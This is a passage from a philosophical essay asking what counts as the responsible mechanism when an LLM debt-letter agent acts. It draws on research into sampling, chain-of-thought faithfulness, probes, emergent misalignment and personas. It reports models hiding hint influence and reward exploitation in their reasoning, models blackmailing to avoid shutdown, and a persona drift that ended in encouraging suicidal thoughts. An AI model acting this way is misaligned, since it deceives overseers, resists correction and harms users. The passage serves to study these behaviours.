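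Now suppose the mechanism also includes the actual draw of 0.05. The note makes no difference, because the draw is below both 0.73 and 0.12. The court order does make a difference, since it lowers the chance of sending to below 0.05. Nothing else has changed, so the agent holds the letter for that reason, and this mechanism passes too. But it passes in the way Fred does, since it could not have reacted to the reason it had, only to a more drastic one. Fischer and Ravizza would need their claim that reactivity is "all of a piece" to connect the two. That claim looks weak here, because we can calculate which reasons are strong enough. The score for "hold" has to lead by about 2.9 at a draw of 0.05 and by about 5.3 at a draw of 0.005, where even the court order would not have stopped the letter.

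The draw helped to produce the act, so Frankfurt's requirement does not exclude it. But the exact firing of Jones's neurons also helped to produce his act, and a kind of mechanism leaves out details like that. The sampler makes a new draw for every token, and the draw has nothing to do with the tenant. If the draw helped to define the kind of mechanism, hardly any two letters would come from the same kind. It seems better to count the network and the sampler together as the mechanism, and to fix the draw only when we check whether a reason made the difference.

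That check requires knowing how the sampler works as well as the probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, distinguish rerunning a changed system from asking what it would have written on the original occasion. The second question has no answer until we specify how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, because two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different answers. The obvious samplers give the same answer when there are only two options, but they can differ when a real model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

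Both groups of researchers use a sampler that adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, "the color of the sea". If we change "blue" to "purple" and draw new random numbers, the model may thank the user for asking. If we reuse the old numbers, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing, replaying the recorded numbers on a prompt that asks for a different mark. If the letting agency's software had recorded its random numbers, we could replay the decision about the tenant in the same way. We should use the sampler that the software ran, not one we choose afterwards.

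### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems like this are not responsible for anything they produce. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an action as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
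4. Language models of the current design lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a person thinks that there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. In Keshet's terms, the person's intentionality is intrinsic and the thermometer's is derived.

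Keshet also argues that giving different answers on different runs does not show that a model chooses among alternatives, since randomness makes an answer indeterminate without making the model its author. This is right, but Keshet's conclusion hardly depends on it. With the temperature close to zero, the letting agent would give practically the same answer every time, and Keshet would still deny that it chooses. And if a person with intrinsic intentionality settled close decisions by a random process in her brain, Keshet's premises don't imply that she would stop being an agent.

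The fourth premise therefore depends on intentionality and ownership. Keshet supports it by arguing that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for understanding what it means. Keshet also draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could acquire meaning from other symbols alone. These arguments would apply equally to a model with no sampler.

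Keshet accepts the compatibilist view that an act can be free if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons, but argues that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. A compatibilist can reply that both descriptions can be true. "Statistical" describes how training produced the scores, while responsiveness depends on how the scores change with the file. Fischer also could not dismiss an agent just because it contains a random step, since his account does not depend on determinism.

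This reply doesn't answer Keshet's point about ownership, because no table of probabilities shows that the letting agent has taken responsibility for anything. It also doesn't show that randomness is harmless. An agent that would always hold the letter seems to have more control than one that holds it 88% of the time, even if both respond to the same reasons.

### Whether probabilities measure degrees of responsibility

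Perhaps we could use the probabilities to judge *how* responsible the agent is. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory to allow for degrees of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all or nothing and say that only blameworthiness comes in degrees.

Coates and Swenson compare two friends who each promise to meet you at the airport and fail to come. Marcia is depressed and cannot get off the couch. Thomas stays at home to watch a film he has seen many times. Each would have gone out for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both are weakly reactive. But Thomas would also have gone if the television had been slightly worse, while only something drastic would have moved Marcia. They hold that a person is more responsible the more closely the actual situation resembles the nearest one in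 which her mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason, which makes Thomas more responsible than Marcia.

For the letting agent, the nearest such situation differs only in the draw, so the agent seems highly responsible. But the same is true of an agent with only a 1% chance of holding the letter. Two situations can be very similar even if one was very unlikely, so the account as it stands doesn't use the probabilities.

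We could instead say that an agent is more responsible the more likely it was to react to the reason it had. The letting agent would then score 0.88 and the other agent 0.01. This ranking is odd because the agent that nearly always spares tenants in hospital counts as more responsible than the other when it fails to spare one. One could defend the ranking by pointing out that Thomas, too, is more to blame because he could so easily have done better. But Thomas's choice shows how little he cared about his friend, while the letter mainly shows that the draw was low. A high chance of holding the letter is evidence that the agent had the capacity to react, but it also makes sending the letter look like bad luck.

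Including the draw does not help. Coates and Swenson deal with Frankfurt cases by comparing only the causes that actually led to the act, which lets them ignore a neuroscientist who never intervened, but the draw was one of those causes. If we keep it fixed, the agent's degree of responsibility depends on how much stronger the reason would have had to be to change the act, and two agents with the same weights and the same file would differ in responsibility because one drew 0.05 and the other 0.005. The temperature also affects the result, and a person at the agency may have set it. The probabilities are a poor measure of the agent's responsibility for one letter, but they do measure how reliably it reacts to illness, which matters a great deal for whether the agency should have used it.

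### Reasoning as a whiteboard

So far the agent has answered in one word. Suppose it first writes a few paragraphs about the tenant's situation, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If this text helps produce the answer, it seems to be part of the mechanism, much as Jones's deliberation is part of his.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard while her memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, she can read the board and add one word. The words let her continue her work, but they may leave out most of her calculations, and she may be using a private shorthand. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text can be essential to the answer without being a true explanation of it. Similarly, a program may need the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to calculate the next number in a sequence, 42, but the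 list does not explain how the program calculated it.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be part of the mechanism that acts without being a faithful explanation of the act. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful only if its steps are causally relevant, the conclusion depends on them, and they are complete and sound. To belong to the mechanism, the text only has to help cause the act. Similarly, a person's deliberation can lead to her act even though she is wrong about her motives.

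### What the text leaves out

Experiments with planted hints show that the written reasoning is often incomplete. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

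Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor, for example, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across hint types, it was lowest for hints that appealed to the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for the stolen key (79.4%).

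The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for acknowledging them was broader. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Training models to reason seems to help. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, so the omissions are not just a product of artificial hints.

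We therefore cannot test the letting agent for receptivity by searching its reasoning for the word "hospital". The agent might take account of the note without mentioning it, or mention the note and decide on other grounds. An influence that the text never mentions may still affect the decision by shaping the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, took 40 pieces of reasoning in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the opening sentences of the old reasoning 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across the reasoning they examined, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a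 hint.

Macar and colleagues also studied scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. They removed individual sentences from the models' reasoning, generated new continuations, and checked that the same idea did not return later. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The reasoning as a whole contributed to the act, but the motive it stated most dramatically seems to have had little effect.

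### Whether the text changes the act

A more direct test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly. They corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. Over about 21,000 trials, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic problems from the hardest set, it did so in 64.5% of cases.

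Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning is mostly decorative on easy tasks and guides the answer on hard ones. The evidence is stronger for the claim about hard tasks. A model that reaches the right answer despite a corrupted step may have ignored the text, or it may have read the step and seen that it was wrong, in which case it was still using the text. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases, but the proportions changed greatly with the instructions they gave the AI system that classified the responses.

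If the pattern holds for the letting agent, the written reasoning may belong to the mechanism for only some letters. When an account contains an obvious clerical error, the model might decide at once. When a tenant has a serious illness, a payment plan and a history of broken promises, the decision might depend on the reasoning the model writes.

### Whether the decision comes first

Researchers have also studied when an answer becomes predictable from a network's internal activity, using a *probe*, a simple program that learns to make this prediction. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes became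 accurate more gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 this happened roughly in step with the text. The results were similar when the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately.

The experiment closest to the letting agency concerns the decision to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that before two small models had written any reasoning, probes could predict with high accuracy whether they would call a tool. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from a tool call, which reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available adjusted the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, while the altered model produced reasoning that led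 it to set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the text can justify a decision the model has already made. If so, the mechanism behind the tool call would be the earlier computation, and the text would be a by-product. But their results also fit another reading. On one test, the strongest push towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases when one of the models reasoned first, and in only 29% when it did not. They also applied the push while the model was writing. The reasoning may therefore have helped the push produce the tool call, which would make it part of the mechanism even though it was a bad argument.

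A successful probe does not prove that a model has decided, either. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on moments just before a model named a wrong option in its reasoning. The probes identified the option it was about to name 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. Part of what looks like an early decision may be preparation for the next word. But with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option, so the result is a reason to interpret probes carefully rather than a general finding about models.

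Training can also affect when the decision forms. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model that directly answers whether to intervene with one trained to reason first. Before the first model had written anything, a probe predicted its decision with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the same stage, the probe scored 0.664 for the second model, hardly better than the 0.631 a program achieved using only the text of the prompt. The second model's decision became readable only near the end of its reasoning. An agency that wanted its agent's reasoning to matter could choose a model trained to reason first.

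### Holding the reasoning fixed

When the text does carry reasons from the file to the act, we should include it in the mechanism. But we cannot hold its words fixed, just as we could not hold a single forward pass fixed. Given a different file, the model would have written different words while following the same procedure of reading the file, writing about it and then answering. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps check this description by examining whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning or by a shortcut around it. If there is a shortcut, we should include that in the mechanism too.

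Written reasoning also changes where chance affects the outcome. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the model's reasoning mentions the hospital note, and the chance of sending the letter is then 0.02. In the tenth run, an unlucky early word leads the reasoning to the arrears, the note never comes up, and the chance of sending is 0.73. Overall, the agent sends the letter in about 9% of runs, and four in five of those letters come from runs where the reasoning missed the note. If missing it means that the model had lost sight of the reason, most of these letters involve a failure to recognise a reason rather than a failure to act on one. To discover this, we would have to run the agent on the same file many times and read its reasoning, because neither the final draw nor a single piece of reasoning would show it.

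## The conversation and the persona active in it

The tenant's file, the model's reasoning and the finished letter are all parts of one conversation, so the mechanism could be the model as it runs on that conversation. This is narrower than the weights, because it leaves out the debt charity's letters, and broader than a forward pass or a circuit. But a model can change character partway through a conversation and then respond to different reasons, so the mechanism might instead be the persona that was active when the model wrote the demand.

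### Instances and threads

Besides the abstract model and the virtual instance (the model as it runs on one conversation), Chalmers considers two other candidates for what we talk to. A *physical instance* is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. A *thread* is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the rule that one instance in a thread succeeds another if the system gives it the conversation so far, including the latest input and output, as context. Each instance therefore has something like a memory of what came before.

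According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers has five criteria for an interlocutor:

1. *Interactivity.* It actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs.
2. *Persistence.* It lasts through the conversation.
3. *Coherence.* Its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
4. *Faithfulness.* The beliefs and desires we attribute to it in theory are the ones it appears to have.
5. *Unity.* It is a single system.

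These beliefs and desires need not be mental states. For Chalmers, something has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief, and he grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some quasi-beliefs.

A physical instance doesn't persist, since one conversation can pass through several data centres. It also isn't coherent, because one machine handles many users' conversations at once. A virtual instance avoids both problems, though it may seem too scattered to be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's answer that a virtual instance is like an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world implement the cart, but shoppers can still put things in it and find them there later.

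Chalmers prefers threads to virtual instances because some services change models during a conversation, for example by sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. If we were talking to a virtual instance, we would be talking to someone new each time the model changed. A thread persists through these changes.

Congdon doubts that a thread has much continuity. In principle, two models could take turns producing the tokens of a single answer, and Congdon expects the answer would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at a very fine scale, where each token comes from the text so far and the weights that produced it. That conclusion goes too far for a single model, because its later passes use what its earlier passes computed. But the possibility of alternating models is a good reason not to infer from a coherent letter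 that a single process wrote it.

### Changing servers and changing models

Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers should have stopped at the virtual instance. They compare moving a conversation to another server with moving it to another model.

When a conversation moves to a new server running the same model, the server rebuilds the KV cache, and with it the model's internal states, almost exactly. If the move came midway through the couplet about the carrot, the plan to end on "rabbit" would come back. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether to describe this as one virtual instance with interruptions or as a series of nearly identical ones.

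Keys and values work only with the model that computed them, so a new model can't use the old cache and has to process the transcript with its own weights. If it took over after the words "His hunger", it might plan a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". It would probably form similar states about the conversation's topic, but many of its other states would differ, and nothing in the conversation would have given a reason for the change. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds, one after the other. They admit that this is debatable, since something similar could conceivably happen to a person during brain surgery.

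Even if they are right, a new mind need not be a new mechanism, since two people can both act from ordinary practical reasoning. Suppose one model starts the tenant's letter and another finishes it. If both respond to the same reasons and get from the file to the letter in the same way, the same kind of mechanism may have operated throughout. If the second model does not respond to illness as a reason, the change matters a great deal. We would have to run both models on altered files to find out which is the case.

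Deciding what to hold fixed is harder if the choice of model depends on the file. Suppose the system sent our tenant's file to a fast model but would have sent a file recording a death to a reasoning model. If the mechanism is the fast model alone, we have to imagine that model handling the file that records a death, and it might not detect the death. If the mechanism includes the routing, that file would have gone to the reasoning model, which would have detected it. Including the routing seems right, because a clerk who passes every death to her supervisor has responded to the death even though the supervisor makes the decision. But she gets no credit for what the supervisor would have done with files she never passes on.

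A whole thread is too broad to be the mechanism. If we counted every model in it, one good model could make the whole thread weakly reactive, including letters that model had no part in. The weights had the same problem on a larger scale. The virtual instance is therefore the better candidate, even for someone who agrees with Chalmers that we talk to threads.

### What to hold fixed in a conversation

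The tenant's file is part of the conversation, so if we held the whole conversation fixed, we could not introduce a new reason. We have to change some of the text, and the obvious choice is to change the file and keep the agency's instructions.

Some text could count either as a reason or as part of the mechanism. Suppose an employee wrote earlier in the conversation that this tenant always pretends to be ill. We could treat the remark as a supposed fact about her, which we may change, or as an influence on how the agent decides, which we should keep. If we keep it, the agent may disregard every hospital note and look unreceptive to reasons. Gossip also affects people in both ways, by informing them and by turning them against someone. A workable rule is to count claims about the tenant as reasons and directions about how to decide as part of the mechanism. The rule is rough, but we can adopt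 it before we know what verdict it leads to.

With this rule, the conversation does well on most of the four tests. It produced the letter, we can hold the relevant part of it fixed, and we can choose the conversation in advance. Its weakness is that conduct can vary widely within a single conversation.

Suppose the agent writes forty letters in one conversation. It handles the first thirty carefully and would have held back any of them because of a death or a serious illness. Then an employee complains at length about tenants who lie, and the agent starts to write like a ruthless debt collector before it reaches our tenant's letter, the thirty-fifth. If the mechanism is the whole conversation, the agent's earlier care counts as evidence that it could have responded to her illness, even though it was behaving differently by then.

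### How one direction can affect many kinds of behaviour

The activations at any point in a network form a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers can find one for a trait such as "evil" from a description in ordinary words. They collect activations that go with the trait and activations that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a *persona vector*. To *steer* the model, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

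h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the persona vector and α is the strength of the push. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, without changing the weights.

Much of the interest in these vectors comes from a chance discovery by Jan Betley. While training a model to write insecure code for another experiment, he asked it about its alignment, and it answered that it was misaligned. He and his colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A model trained on secure code did not give such answers.

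Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rates of misalignment are hard to compare across such studies because they depend on the questions and the grading. Wang and colleagues graded more strictly than the original experiment, counting only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

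To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after the training. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest represents what they call a "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards it produced malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment. Further training on 200 harmless examples also fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

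Beckmann and Butlin think that these directions act as gateways. One model, after narrow training similar to training on insecure code, chose Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Such training is unlikely to have taught the model whom to invite, so the pathways that lead to such answers must already have been in the weights, and the training made them accessible. Steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the late ones, which fits this view, as we would expect this pattern if the direction helps to select a pathway early on.

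If they are right, the same hospital note could lead to a delay under one setting of the network and a threat under another, even with the same weights and instructions. This makes the persona a serious candidate for the mechanism that acts.

### Simulators and the persona selection model

There are two main accounts of where these characters come from. On the *simulator* view, a language model can generate any character its training text has prepared it for, and these characters are so numerous and brief that it makes little sense to treat any of them as an individual. Congdon is sympathetic to this view and points out that a single instruction to play a villain immediately reverses a model's apparent beliefs. An instruction to behave like a Python interpreter leaves hardly any character.

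Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop this picture in *The Persona Selection Model*. They agree that models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. But they think the later training that turns the model into an assistant refines one particular character, and that this character's traits can largely explain the assistant's behaviour. On their account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A model trained to slip security flaws into a stranger's code therefore becomes generally malicious, because someone who does that is more likely to be malicious in other ways too.

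This explanation correctly predicts the surprising result that a model does not become broadly misaligned when researchers train it on the same insecure code but change the prompts to ask for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is no evidence of malice. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the features that control misalignment and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination, which further supports the explanation.

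The simulator view is right that a model can play far more characters than anyone could usefully count as agents. The persona selection model better explains why a few recur unprompted. Whether those few are distinct enough to count as mechanisms depends on how the model represents them.

### A map of 275 roles

The most systematic study of this is by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in every role under five instructions. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

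Only 4 directions explained 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end, close to the default assistant, and characters such as ghosts and bards at the other. Lu and colleagues defined an *Assistant Axis* that runs from the average role to the default assistant. The axis seems to come partly from the original training text, because steering a model along it before any assistant training already produces more helpful human characters.

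They then followed the models' positions on the axis through conversations with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, though moving away from it does not always lead to harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

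To test whether the position on the axis matters causally, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which stops the activations from falling below a chosen level τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along it. If v has length 1, τ is 4 and the activations are at 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings them up to 4. If they are at 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, with no overall loss on tests of ability. The capped Llama also identified the suicidal user's distress.

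A model's position on the axis therefore affects what it does. But none of the three models was among the strongest of its time, all of them ran without a reasoning mode, and AI systems played the users. Lu and colleagues also suspect that a straight line cannot capture everything about the assistant.

### Deep personas and shallow roles

Many of the 275 roles may be too shallow to count as personas. For example, Beckmann and Butlin say there is no Charles Darwin persona, although a model can play Darwin convincingly.

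They draw this distinction from experiments on how far a character changes a model's internal judgments. In one study, models that played historical figures largely kept their own internal representation of which statements are true, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. In another, the helpful assistant refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model that researchers had pushed much deeper into the character did not refuse them. A model can therefore play a role while keeping its underlying persona. If the letting agency had only asked for a firm tone, the agent might have sounded like a debt collector and still held back a letter to someone who had died.

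Deep personas seem to affect how a model evaluates things, as well as what it writes. Beckmann and Butlin describe an internal direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the default assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it is strongly active for phishing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models also encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, so a tool for measuring a trait may work less well once the model has left the assistant persona.

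Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas occupy separate regions that a model tends to enter and does not easily leave. They are most confident about the assistant region. The evil persona is a second candidate, since models trained on bad medical advice shift in very similar directions to models trained on advice about extreme sports. A third is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious character that some users believe they have awakened.

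Lu and colleagues' results support this only in part. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which was a much weaker predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous answer. That does not look like a character that resists change, although the latest message itself reflects the conversation so far. Lu and colleagues also told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading. Ordinary practical questions gradually brought it back towards the assistant, and it then refused half the time to explain how to get a fake passport. This is good evidence that models return to the assistant, but weaker evidence that other personas have clear boundaries.

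### Two experiments on how a persona persists

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using Lu and colleagues' conversation in which the model gradually comes to behave like Aura.

In the first, they capped the activations only while the model was writing. Its answers stayed close to the assistant, but its activations while it read the user's messages were nearly the same as in the uncapped conversation. They infer that while the model reads, the persona is not active and the model uses the axis to represent the user.

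The second experiment tested how a persona could return after such a gap. The researchers took the activations stored in the KV cache for the model's earlier answers and shifted them towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a language model with the altered one. On twelve other questions, the alteration lowered its average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The model seems to recover its persona partly by attending to its own past states.

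Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary. The results come from one model and one conversation, and the altered model still gave some Aura-like answers, perhaps because the conversation still contained the old text.

If the results hold more generally, the letting agent's model, which reads the tenant's file as input, might extract the fact that she is in intensive care in much the same way under any persona. The persona would then mainly affect what the model does with the fact, and the failure would be closer to one of reactivity than of receptivity. But the experiment measured only one axis during reading. The finding that personas affect how a model represents truth and value suggests that recognising a reason may depend on the persona too.

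### Whether a persona is a separate mind

Beckmann and Butlin derive two views of AI minds from this research. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. When the agent turns into a debt collector, one mind ends and another begins. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of processes in a model that run whenever a certain persona is active. The same mind would then return whenever the model became the debt collector again, in this conversation or any other.

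The instance-persona view conflicts with how we usually think about people. Phineas Gage was a responsible and well-liked railway worker until an iron rod passed through his brain in an accident. He became impulsive and difficult, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Still, we usually think one man lived through the accident and changed. Supporters of the view can reply that Gage kept his body, while an AI system has no body that could play the same role, so we have to identify its mind by its pattern of dispositions.

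This reply does not deal with memory. Gage remembered his life before the accident, and a new persona can likewise draw on everything in the conversation so far, including internal states that formed under the old persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind can therefore start out connected to someone else's mental life. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real drawback.

The problem for the model-persona view is that two conversations with Aura share no memories. If the users tell Aura conflicting things, then on this view one mind will believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs several copies of an uploaded engineer at once. The copies know nothing of each other, but it is natural to say that they are all him. Similarly, a user who lost access to Aura and later got the same model to produce the same character would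 naturally feel that she had Aura back. This view needs clear boundaries between personas more than the other does, because we have to recognise the same persona in different conversations.

A persona could also be a personality rather than a mind, since one mind can change its personality and two minds can have similar ones. Beckmann and Butlin think this view is coherent but that we need not accept it, and they prefer to locate minds where there are coherent values. For questions of responsibility, the persona could likewise be a trait or setting of the mechanism rather than the mechanism itself.

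### The persona as mechanism

Treating the persona as the mechanism lets us separate the careful letters from the ruthless ones, which we could not do with the weights or the whole conversation. The difference corresponds to something inside the network that researchers can measure and change. With capping, they can keep the activations within the assistant's range while they change the tenant's file, whereas nobody can hold Fred's fear fixed so exactly.

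It is less clear that the persona produces the act. Saying that the collector persona wrote the letter may be like saying that a clerk's bad temper wrote it. The model-persona view avoids this problem by referring to the processes at work under the persona, but Beckmann and Butlin suspect that personas share most of those processes and only adjust how they operate. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish Lu and colleagues' roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably concerns content and wording, which we would expect to include the tenant's illness and payment plan. This suggests that a persona alone leaves out much of what carries reasons from the file to the letter, although the percentages don't measure causal importance.

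Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model has aims of its own. Some people suspect that it does, and that it only acts the part of the assistant. If so, the mechanism is whatever chooses the performance, and the persona is only part of what it produces. Others compare the model to an operating system that runs the assistant but has no aims. There would then be no hidden decision-maker, and the case for looking for the mechanism in the persona would be stronger.

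Treating the persona as the mechanism can also excuse too much. If the collector never recognises illness as a reason, the demand came from an unresponsive mechanism, even if the same model had behaved well ten letters earlier. The cheat who overlooked his partner's interests had the same excuse. We do not usually excuse people because a bad mood kept them from noticing other people's troubles. The excuse would be stronger if personas had sharp boundaries that researchers could find without knowing the verdict on responsibility, but there is still little evidence for such boundaries.

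Reasons can also change the persona. Emotional disclosures moved the models Lu and colleagues studied away from the assistant persona, and practical questions brought them back. Adding a distressed letter from the tenant to the file may therefore change the persona. If the persona is the mechanism, we have to hold it fixed artificially or disregard everything the agent does after it changes. But suppose an angry clerk reads in a file that the tenant has died, and immediately calms down. We would say that she responded to the news. It would be strange to say that her angry mechanism failed to respond and was replaced by a calm one. This comparison favours treating the persona as one of the mechanism's settings, which can change in response to a reason.

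### Verdicts on the thirty-fifth letter

We can compare the verdicts by adding some details to the case. While the agent stays in the collector persona, only a court order will stop it from sending a demand. A file that records a death or a full payment would bring back its careful manner, and the agent would then hold the letter. A note about illness, even a very serious illness, would not bring that manner back. The last column of the table concerns Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement that the agent be able to recognise the reason that was actually there.

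| What we count as the mechanism | Does it pass the original test? | Can it recognise the tenant's illness as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The model at any point in this conversation | Yes | Yes, as it would have in the first thirty letters |
| The model as the conversation stood before her letter, with the persona free to change | Yes | No |
| The collector persona in this conversation | No, because it recognises no moral reasons | No |
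| The collector persona in any conversation with this model | It depends on the other conversations | It depends on the other conversations |

The instance-persona view suggests the third of these mechanisms, and the model-persona view suggests the fourth. The fourth has part of the same problem as the weights, because whether this letter came from a responsive mechanism could depend on what the collector does for some other business.

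The second description seems best. It keeps the agency's instructions and the employee's complaints about tenants in general, which had already affected the agent, and changes only the facts about the tenant. With this description, we do not credit the agent with care it had stopped taking, and we count a return to that care as a response to the file. The agent then passes Fischer and Ravizza's test but has Tony's problem, so on Todd and Tognazzini's view it is not responsible for ignoring the tenant's illness. It could still be responsible for ignoring her payment plan, if it could have recognised the plan as a reason after the employee's complaints.

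## The agent scaffold of tools, memory and other models

A model can respond only to what is in its conversation, and in an AI agent the scaffold supplies most of that text. It also determines what happens to the model's answer. If a letting agency's software never shows the model a tenant's hospital note, or blocks the letter the model writes, we cannot tell from the model alone whether the tenant's illness will affect what the system does. The mechanism might therefore be the whole scaffolded system.

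### One cycle of an agent

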